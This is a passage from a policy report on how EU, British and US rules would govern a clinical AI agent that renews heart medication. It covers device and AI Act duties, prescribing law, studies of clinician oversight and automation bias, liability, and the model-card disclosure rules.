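Software that only executes rules written by people is not an AI system under the AI Act. A program that only applied NICE's monitoring rule to coded laboratory results would be a medical device but would fall outside the AI Act. Adding a language model to read the clinical notes would bring the product under the AI Act as well.

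### What high-risk status demands

| Subject | The maker | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identifies foreseeable risks, including misuse, and reduces them throughout the product's life | Follows the instructions and suspends use if the system appears dangerous |
| Data quality | Uses relevant, representative data with as few errors as possible, and looks for bias | Ensures that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
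| Human oversight | Designs the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assigns oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support |
| Accuracy | Achieves an appropriate level and states it in the instructions | Has no separate duty to measure it |
| Monitoring after sale | Collects and analyses data on how the system performs | Watches the system in use and reports risks and serious incidents |

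The Act also has rules on logging and disclosure, but it sets no minimum accuracy. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of its recommended renewals. A European maker with a similar result would have to state its figure and argue that the remaining risk was acceptable. A notified body could disagree, though it would have no legal accuracy threshold to apply.

The Act's oversight duty doesn't require a person to approve every output. The degree of oversight required increases with the system's risk and autonomy, and the system's design must help staff remain aware of automation bias.

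The data-quality duty is difficult for a company that builds on someone else's language model, because the company may know little about the training data. It is unsettled how far the duty applies to a general-purpose model that another company trained, but the Act requires the maker and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply.

The hospital's duties come from its role as a "deployer", the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Hogan Lovells distinguishes this from a "user" in device law, which can be an individual nurse or a patient. A hospital can also become a "provider", the Act's term for the maker. If it used a general chatbot to renew prescriptions for heart drugs, it would change the system's purpose to a high-risk one and take on all of the maker's duties.

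If the agent harmed someone, the maker would report the harm mainly under device law. The MDR gives the maker 15 days to report most serious incidents and 10 days to report a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health. For medical devices, the only further reports the AI Act requires are of breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

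These high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For medical devices, the duties now apply from August 2028, not August 2027 as many older guides say.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidelines on combining AI Act duties with product law |
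| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which overlapping duties makers may limit |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
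| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The MDR already applies in full, so a company launching the agent today would need a device certificate but would not yet have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

A product already on the market by 2 August 2028 can stay outside these requirements until its maker significantly changes the design. The date that counts is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, which suits language-model products badly. Replacing the underlying model would probably end the exemption, so a maker could keep an outdated one to avoid the paperwork. The 2030 deadline ends the exemption for systems intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals.

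### The pending revision of the device regulation

The European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR on 16 December 2025. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists the changes that have attracted the most comment, including looser classification for certain devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification. The important proposals for clinical AI are to soften Rule 11 and to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I.

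Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to products in Section B, and the Commission writes comparable requirements into the product's own law. In the Omnibus, the European Union moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. It also required the Commission to have replacement rules for machinery in place by August 2028. The articles that those rules must reflect cover the manufacturer's main duties but do not include Article 26, which sets out the hospital's duties. If lawmakers moved medical devices to Section B on the same terms, the duty to assign trained people to oversee the agent could disappear, because the MDR deals mostly with manufacturers and sellers.

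Relaxing Rule 11 could have a similar effect without any change to the AI Act. Software moved down to class I would not need a notified body, so it would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1).

The proposal is not yet law. In late November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported that the European Parliament would vote on it in December. The Parliament's health committee has since adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on a final text, so a company planning a 2028 launch can't be sure which rules will apply.

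### Is the combination duplicative?

Under the MDR, the agent's maker already needs a risk file, a quality system, technical documentation, clinical evidence and a surveillance plan. The AI Act also requires most of these. The nuclear medicine association EANM (2026) calls certification overly complex, slow and expensive, particularly for software and for devices that hospitals build themselves. It fears that patients will wait longer for new tools, but credits the MDR with improving safety. Speakers at a Barcelona conference also called for simpler rules, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

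The EU's AI Board and the MDCG (2025), a group of national device authorities, advise that one notified body can assess a product under the AI Act and EU medical device law together. A maker can also add the AI Act's controls to its existing quality system. This saves paperwork, but the maker must still meet every requirement of both laws.

On the other side, Germany's TÜV association warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the MDR reform could quietly remove medical devices from the AI Act. Its members earn money from testing and certification, so it has an interest in keeping the rules, just as EANM's members have an interest in cheaper approval for the software they develop. Its argument still has merit, because the Omnibus itself lists risks that general product law was not written for, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency.

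The complaint about duplication is strongest for risk management and quality systems, and weakest for representative data and the hospital's duties. The Omnibus already lets the Commission limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act where product law gives at least equal protection. This remedy is narrower than moving the whole sector. It would remove repetition for the maker but leave the hospital's duties under Article 26 intact. It seems the better option, at least until the Commission has tried it.

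### What the European Health Data Space requires of records

An agent can pass every product test and still fail because it can't read a record from another hospital. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will require EHR systems to exchange certain kinds of data in a common European format. The Commission must specify this format by 26 March 2027, including the data fields and the coding systems and values for each field. The regulation does not choose between vocabularies such as SNOMED CT and ICD, so the Commission's specification will determine which codes an agent encounters.

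Each EHR system must contain two standard components, one for exchanging data and one for logging access. The manufacturer tests them, declares that they conform and adds the CE mark, without involving a notified body. A manufacturer that claims its medical device or high-risk AI system works with these components must also prove that the product meets the relevant requirements.

Patient summaries, electronic prescriptions and dispensing records must be exchangeable from March 2029, but laboratory results only from March 2031. This two-year gap could be dangerous for the lisinopril patient, because an agent might see the cardiologist's spironolactone prescription in the common format but not the potassium test that shows whether the drug is safe.

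Patients will also be able to restrict which parts of their record health professionals see, and the system will not normally reveal that a restriction exists. If a drug or diagnosis is missing from the record, an agent therefore couldn't assume that the patient doesn't take the drug or have the condition, and it would still need to ask her what she takes.

### Who may prescribe in Britain

Regulation 214 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 forbids selling or supplying a prescription-only medicine without a prescription from an "appropriate practitioner". The term covers doctors and dentists, as well as nurses, pharmacists and certain other professionals who have a prescribing qualification, but it does not cover software. Some groups may prescribe only within limits. Lisinopril and spironolactone are both prescription-only, so a pharmacist who knowingly supplied them on an AI agent's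 sole authority would break the law.

An electronic prescription needs an advanced electronic signature, created by means under the signatory's sole control. An AI agent that signed with a general practitioner's credentials while she was seeing other patients would not meet that requirement.

The agent could lawfully prepare the renewal, find the overdue test and present both to a prescriber to sign. In Britain, repeat dispensing can also reduce the number of signatures. A prescriber authorises up to a year's supply in advance, and the pharmacist asks about changes in the patient's health before handing over each instalment. An agent could check for overdue blood tests between instalments and quickly alert the pharmacist, without being given the power to prescribe.

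### Device rules and NHS safety standards

Great Britain still classifies devices under regulations from 2002, which predate Rule 11. Much decision-support software remains in class I, so its maker assesses it without outside review and registers it with the medicines regulator, the MHRA. The lisinopril agent could probably reach the British market with less outside scrutiny than in the EU, although the government has long planned to move software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

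In England, two NHS standards partly fill this gap, and they apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the product. Both organisations must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. They must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the remaining risks are acceptable.

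The manufacturer's log for the lisinopril agent might list the hazard "renews an ACE inhibitor without a recent potassium result". One cause could be a result filed under an unexpected LOINC code, and the possible harm would be fatal hyperkalaemia. The manufacturer might respond with a hard stop that blocks the renewal whenever the agent can't find a recent result. The hospital would then have to check that its laboratory feed supplies the codes and units this control relies on. The manufacturer can't do this for every customer, so a separate standard for the hospital makes sense.

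Both standards depend on the organisations' honesty and skill, because no regulator routinely approves a safety case before the software goes live. They also set no accuracy threshold. A hospital could describe a hazard well and still underestimate how often it occurs.

### The AI Airlock and the National Commission

The MHRA has run the AI Airlock since 2024 to learn how to regulate products that existing assessment methods don't suit. Companies test their products with the regulator, the NHS and technical experts, in simulated or supervised settings. One early product used a language model to answer clinicians' questions from medical guidelines, which raised the problem of invented answers. Testing the lisinopril agent in the Airlock could produce useful evidence, but unlike Utah's scheme, the Airlock doesn't suspend the law on who may prescribe, and taking part is not an approval.

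In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a non-statutory expert body to advise on a new framework, according to its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. The body's call for evidence drew 761 responses. About 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls usually have a stake or a strong opinion, so this figure doesn't measure public opinion.

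The Commission published its final report on 10 September 2026. The Royal College of Radiologists (RCR), which took part in the work, lists faster access to effective AI, continuous monitoring in real use, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* highlights a proposal to give new products access in stages instead of through a single decision. An L-plate is the sign that British learner drivers put on their cars.

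For the agent, staged authorisation might mean starting in a few clinics with stable patients and expanding only if the results were good. Utah's pilot also proceeds in stages, but they lead to renewals without prior physician review. The British proposal has a different emphasis. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, told Healthcare Management that patients want AI to support clinicians, not replace them. The recommendations have no legal force, and the government and the MHRA have yet to decide which to adopt.

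### Where each system would stop the lisinopril agent

| What the agent does | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the patient's record with the guideline and shows her doctor the overdue test | Stops at device law until a notified body certifies it | May proceed once the maker meets device rules, and in the NHS in England the safety standards |
| Recommends renewal for a doctor to sign | The same | The same |
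| Advises the patient directly | The same, with closer attention to whether she can use it safely | Device rules apply, with closer attention to whether she can use it safely |
| Sends the renewal itself | Stops at prescribing law, even with a certificate | Stops at the Human Medicines Regulations, even with a complete safety case |

The EU would stop even the most modest version of the agent earlier than Britain would, because it requires an outside body to assess software that British rules often let the maker assess. Neither would let the agent renew lisinopril by itself. EU medicines law defines a prescription as one issued by "a professional person qualified to do so", and national laws specify who qualifies.

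Allowing AI to prescribe would require a change in the law, not just a waiver for one company. British ministers would have to amend the 2012 Regulations. An EU country would have to change its own law and reconcile the change with the European definition. Other EU countries could still refuse to honour the AI's prescriptions, because the EU's rules on cross-border prescriptions cover only those issued by a member of a regulated health profession.

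## Approval by a clinician: where law requires it and what it catches

In Britain and the EU, a qualified prescriber has to sign the lisinopril renewal, however good the agent's recommendation is. Her signature doesn't show whether she opened the patient's chart first or only glanced at the agent's summary, and experiments on how many errors this approval stops have had mixed results.

### When the clinician looks

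A clinician can review an agent's work before each action, after every case, on a sample of cases, or only when the agent escalates. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes several services that use such arrangements. At K Health, a virtual clinic, a chatbot interviews the patient and suggests treatments, and a clinician reviews every prescription before it goes out. The telehealth company Alan has a general practitioner rate every reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes, and the doctor can take over the conversation. ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India, passes on only the questions it cannot answer, and nurse-midwives vote on the reply.

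| When the clinician reviews | Example | If the agent wrongly renews lisinopril |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action | K Health; the first phase of Utah's pilot | The doctor can stop the prescription before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Afterwards, every case | Utah's second phase | The patient may already have the tablets, but the doctor can call her in for a blood test |
| Afterwards, a sample | Utah's third phase | Probably nobody looks at her case |
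| Only on escalation | ASHABot | Nobody looks, because the agent found no reason to escalate |

### Laws that reserve decisions for a person

California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, governs how insurers decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", "may deny or modify requests for authorization of health care services" on that ground, according to the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024). An analysis for the California Assembly shows that insurers already had to leave these decisions to licensed professionals. SB 1120 added that an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and that decisions must rest on the patient's own records, not "solely on a group dataset", according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New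 AI Law For Health Insurers*. A health plan that wilfully breaks these rules commits a crime, according to the California Legislature (2025). The law doesn't cover employers' self-funded plans, which federal law largely shields from state insurance rules.

The ban on software decisions does not mention approvals, so insurers can probably let software grant requests, although the law also reserves determinations of medical necessity in general for licensed professionals. Being stricter about refusals makes sense for an insurer, because a wrong approval mainly costs money, whereas the patient is harmed by a wrong refusal. The same rule would not suit a prescribing agent, because its wrong approvals can also injure someone.

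The lisinopril patient is 66 and could be in a Medicare Advantage plan, a private plan that provides Medicare benefits. Since 2024, federal regulations have required these plans to base decisions about medical necessity on Medicare's coverage criteria and the individual's medical history, "physician recommendations, and clinical notes". Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review the decision. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, said in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but may not end the care based on the prediction alone. CMS proposed further rules on AI later that year but did not include them in its final rule of April 2025.

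Illinois passed a stricter law in August 2025, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect immediately. A licensed therapist may not let AI "make independent therapeutic decisions", hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only with "review and approval by the licensed professional". Only licensed professionals may offer therapy to the public, so a company can't avoid the rule by selling an AI therapist directly. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

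California, Illinois and CMS all specify who must decide, but none sets a minimum review time or lists which records the reviewer must open. An insurer can produce a signature much more easily than proof that anyone read the file.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, tested whether physicians notice a language model's errors. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians received recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

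Physicians offered unaltered advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. A doctor who has to approve an agent's decision can't avoid seeing it, so she may be more exposed to flawed advice than the participants were.

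Experience only partly protects clinicians from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Few hospitals would keep a product with that error rate, but clinicians could come to trust an agent in the same way after it had handled routine renewals correctly for weeks.

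Clinicians also sometimes accept recommendations they doubt. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong recommendations. This poses a problem for the FDA's exemption for decision support, which relies on explanations to keep the doctor's judgment independent.

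Reviewers also reject correct AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a precancerous condition of the gullet, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached wrong diagnoses in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct decision that the AI supported.

### Doctors who approve an AI's plan

Google has built a version of its AMIE system that interviews patients without giving them any individual diagnosis or advice. A separate AI agent screens each reply to enforce this. The system then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A doctor edits both and either approves the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

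Vedadi and colleagues tested this arrangement on 60 scenarios with patient actors. They compared AMIE with early-career doctors and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who did the same job under the same restrictions. The overseeing doctors did not know who had taken the history. They accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent raters judged the overall quality after oversight favourably in 68% of cases handled by AMIE, 35% of those handled by early-career doctors and 43% of those handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, who had no training in holding back advice during text consultations.

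The overseeing doctors' contribution is less clear. Across all three groups, they thought about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed clinically significant changes. Yet their edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only about four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The raters approved of the doctors' final decisions in half of AMIE's cases, and most often complained that the doctor had not edited the notes appropriately.

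Some of the edits mattered. The doctors consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented and often added tests or more urgent care. They also told the researchers that the system gave them too few ways to contact the patient. The raters may have wanted a different kind of note. Still, one might have expected a review that took about 60% as long as a full text consultation to improve more diagnoses.

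### Software that checks the clinician

At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, clinicians make the decisions and software called AI Consult reviews them. It reads the record as they fill it in and returns a green, yellow or red rating. Clinicians must acknowledge a red warning before they can continue, but they don't have to change their decision. Most are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship.

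*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared care with and without AI Consult across nearly 40,000 patient visits. Penda randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had used it, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult, but two raters of the same visit often disagreed on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model ran the tool, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters.

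The benefit depended heavily on management. In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small and could have been due to chance. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and showed clinicians how their rates of unresolved red warnings compared with their peers' rates. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%.

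In a later randomised trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied outcomes among 9,691 patients enrolled at Penda's clinics. They published the results in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Clinicians with AI Consult kept better records, and reviewers were more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate.

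An expert panel in the trial also examined 1,000 red warnings. It rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 716 cases, at least 521 of which must have involved ignoring some or all of the advice. In this sample, clinicians used their final say to disregard good advice, in whole or in part, far more often than they could have used it to block bad advice.

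### Why agreement overstates safety

Companies and regulators often report the results of clinician review as concordance, the share of cases in which the reviewer agrees with the system. The 91% agreement on renewals in Utah is one such figure. Cases in which the reviewer and the system make the same mistake count as agreement, so they raise concordance.

Reviewers who see the agent's answer first may adopt its mistakes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied this with 13 doctors in Spain and 260 simulated consultations about difficult cases. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in about 56% of cases if they could see the suggestion and in 39% if they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 39% means that difficult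 cases often mislead doctors and software in the same way.

Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 decisions right, the reviewer agrees with all 90, and the Spanish rates apply to the ten errors. Concordance would be about 96% if the reviewer saw the agent's answer first and 94% if she didn't. Both figures are higher than the agent's accuracy of 90%.

A reviewer who, like the physicians in Utah, sees only what the agent gathered lacks whatever it missed. If the agent misses the spironolactone, the doctor doesn't see it either, and the approval still counts as an agreement.

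Blinded review would correct much of this. A clinician would receive the original request and the full record, not the agent's summary, and would decide before seeing the agent's decision. A second clinician would judge the disagreements and some of the agreements without knowing which decision came from the agent. Later facts, such as the potassium result from the patient's next blood test, should settle the matter where possible.

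Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, came close to this with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. AMIE interviewed each patient before an urgent-care visit while a physician watched live, ready to stop the chat if she saw a risk of harm. No chat had to be stopped, though 100 conversations are too few to reveal rare dangers. In 90% of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one, which the researchers took from the patient's chart eight weeks after the visit. Three clinicians rated AMIE's and the treating clinicians' plans without knowing which was which, and found them similar in safety but the clinicians' more practical and cost-effective. The two sets of diagnoses were similar in quality, but this may be partly because the treating clinicians had received AMIE's list before the visit.

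An AI system reviewing a clinician's diagnosis also needs to be blinded to it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, instructed an AI system to reason independently and had it give its opinion either before or after the clinician's. In a sample of cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the AI's output 48% of the time when the AI had seen them first and 3% when it had not, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*.

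### Who answers for an error

If the lisinopril patient develops hyperkalaemia after a careless renewal, her lawyers will probably start with the clinician who signed it. They would normally have to show that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the professional standard and caused the injury by doing so. The agent's recommendation is not a defence by itself, because clinicians remain responsible for the prescriptions they sign.

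Courts generally treat a guideline as evidence of the standard of care, not as the standard itself. In a typical American case, an expert witness testifies about what a reasonable clinician would have done and may cite a guideline in support. The other side can reply that the guideline did not fit the patient. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision, and whether that opinion withstands logical analysis. A guideline can help answer both questions.

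The patient's potassium test was long overdue under the American heart failure guideline, so a full renewal would be hard to defend. The fact that many patients go without the recommended tests would not necessarily excuse the clinician, because a common practice can still be negligent. The clinician's position would be worse if the agent had displayed the overdue test and the clinician had approved the renewal within seconds.

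A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it may also be negligent in how it chooses, tests or supervises an AI agent. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a jury could consider the hospital's bylaws and accreditation standards as evidence of what it should have done. If a hospital required doctors to check potassium before approving a renewal but gave them no time to do so, a plaintiff could use that policy as evidence against the hospital.

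The developer is often harder to sue. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, which can face stricter liability rules. Makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices can also often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is then expected to protect the patient. That defence is much weaker if the agent acts without a doctor. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

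### The case for mandatory approval and the case against

Clinicians who must approve an AI's output catch some errors before they reach the patient. The doctors who oversaw AMIE removed invented details, and reviewing physicians in Utah held back some renewals that the system would have granted. Clinicians can also examine the patient and may know her circumstances. A supporter of SB 1120, quoted by the California Senate, argued that an algorithm "does not fully know and understand a patient's medical history". This objection is strong against an insurer's tool that relies on group data, but weaker against an agent that reads the whole record.

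The case against requiring a clinician's approval is that review uses scarce time and often adds little. A patient may also run out of lisinopril while she waits for it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model alone scored higher than the physicians did with or without it. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. It also warns that doctors who rely on a machine may lose the skills they need to check it.

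Better-designed collaboration can improve diagnostic accuracy. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians and the AI each gave an opinion, and the system then showed where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 82 to 85%, compared with 75% for clinicians with conventional resources. Most of this research concerns diagnosis, which is usually harder than a renewal, and uses models that have since been replaced. Newer models make fewer errors, but reviewers may become less alert to the ones that remain.

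Requiring a clinician to approve every action is therefore easiest to justify while an agent is new, when a mistake would be hard to reverse, or when the clinician has information the agent lacks. It is hard to justify as a permanent substitute for specific checks. For the lisinopril patient, a rule that stops the agent from renewing the prescription without a recent potassium result would catch the overdue test whenever the laboratory data are complete. A doctor who signs the agent's summary would catch it only if she thought to look, and her time would be better spent on the patients whose renewals the rule stops.

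## What must be disclosed to clinicians and patients

A doctor can question the agent's summary of a lisinopril request only if she knows what the agent read and what it didn't check. The hospital that bought the agent needs to know how well it performed in tests, and the patient may not realise that software handled her request. The most detailed American disclosure rule serves clinicians and hospitals and ends on 28 December 2026.

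### Source attributes under HTI-1

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, runs a certification programme for EHR software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC (2024) revised the programme's criteria for decision support in its HTI-1 rule. Since January 2025, a certified product that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to offer users 31 "source attributes", which together form what many people call a model card.

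| Subject | What the lisinopril agent's maker might have to state |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Recommends whether to renew lisinopril for adults; unsuitable for first prescriptions or during pregnancy |
| Developer and funding | The company's name and who paid for the work |
| Training data | Which records it learned from, and how many came from patients with both heart failure and kidney disease |
| Demographic data | Uses age and sex to estimate kidney function; does not use race |
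| Fairness | How the company looked for and reduced bias during development |
| Validation | Error rates at a hospital that supplied no training data |
| Maintenance | How often the company retests the agent and corrects its faults |

The description must be in plain language, but a link to it is enough, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A doctor might therefore never see the description unless she looked for it.

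A tool counts as predictive if it uses relationships learned from training data to produce an output such as a prediction or recommendation. A language model that recommends renewals is predictive, but a program that only applies a guideline's written rules is not.

The duty also depends on who supplies the tool. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that if a certified EHR vendor includes the agent in its product, the vendor must provide the attributes, even if another company developed the agent. If the hospital buys the same agent separately, the EHR vendor does not have to provide them, even when the agent's output reaches the doctor through the EHR, according to *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024). Doctronic, which deals directly with patients, would also fall outside the rule.

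### HTI-5 removes the duty

Less than a year after the model card requirement took effect, ONC proposed to abolish it in a rule called HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to the California Attorney General (2026). The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 criteria but still abolishes the model card requirement.

HTI-5 also ends vendors' duties to manage the risks of their predictive tools and keep the source attributes up to date, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). Until then, the HTI-1 duties remain in the regulations.

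In the same rule, ONC plans to prioritize data interfaces that "move beyond read-only interactions" (ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026)). An agent could use such an interface to write orders, so federal certification may make agents easier to connect as it stops requiring vendors to describe them.

### Did anyone read the model cards?

In arguing for repeal, ONC says that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that other federal rules already deal with unsafe or discriminatory algorithms, according to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC also argues in the proposal, as quoted by Healthcare Dive, that no public evidence showed the cards had improved patient care. But the requirement was less than a year old, so there had been little time to collect any.

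EHR vendors had complained about the burden from the start. Electronic Health Reporter's *Concerns and Uncertainty in the Wake of Sweeping HTI-1 Rule* reports that they thought the deadlines left too little time to build and test the changes. The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion from all its changes combined, so the figure doesn't show what the model cards cost.

ONC is probably right about clinicians. A busy doctor who needs to know that a patient's potassium test is overdue has little use for a page about training data. The FDA's exemption for decision support already encourages developers to have software show facts like the overdue test. But most public comments opposed the repeal, and Nonalgorithmic reports that some identified hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software as other readers of the cards. A purchasing committee may read a card only once, before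 it signs the contract, so counting how often doctors open cards during care misses the cards' main use.

Relying on other regulators also leaves a gap, because much decision-support software is exempt from FDA review. For exempt tools, the card was often the only description of training and testing that a federal rule required.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, and Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* predicts that some contracts and customers will still require it. A large hospital chain can insist on getting it, but a rural clinic may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. Vendors could also have to answer a different questionnaire for every customer, which might cost them more than filling out one standard card. A shorter card for buyers would have met most of ONC's objections without this drawback.

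Disclosure depends on honest vendors. In 2020 the EHR company Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle allegations, including that it took money from an opioid manufacturer to design alerts that would increase opioid prescribing. Certified products already had to identify who funded their decision support, yet doctors who saw the alerts did not know about the payments.

A model card would not necessarily show how a tool performs in use, either. Nonalgorithmic describes records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. The vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denied care, which makes these figures important to anyone judging the tool. They became public through a lawsuit over government records, not through a model card.

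### The duty to look for discrimination

The nondiscrimination rule that ONC cites implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and applies to organisations that receive federal health funding, including nearly every American hospital. Under regulations from 2024, these organisations may not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability when they use "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

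The rule covers simple formulas as well as AI. The lisinopril agent uses age and sex to estimate creatinine clearance, so a hospital would have to examine it. The hospital does not have to remove either input, because both make the estimate more accurate. Race is more troubling, because older eGFR formulas gave Black patients a higher eGFR than other patients with the same blood test result. An agent that still used one of these formulas could place a Black patient above the spironolactone limit of 30 when the current formula would place her below it.

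Section 1557 doesn't require the hospital to tell patients about the tool, or the vendor to tell the hospital which inputs the tool uses. Certification has required the vendor to state in a model card whether its tool uses demographic data. After 28 December, hospitals must still look for this data among the tool's inputs, but certification will no longer require the vendor to disclose it.

### Instructions for use in the EU

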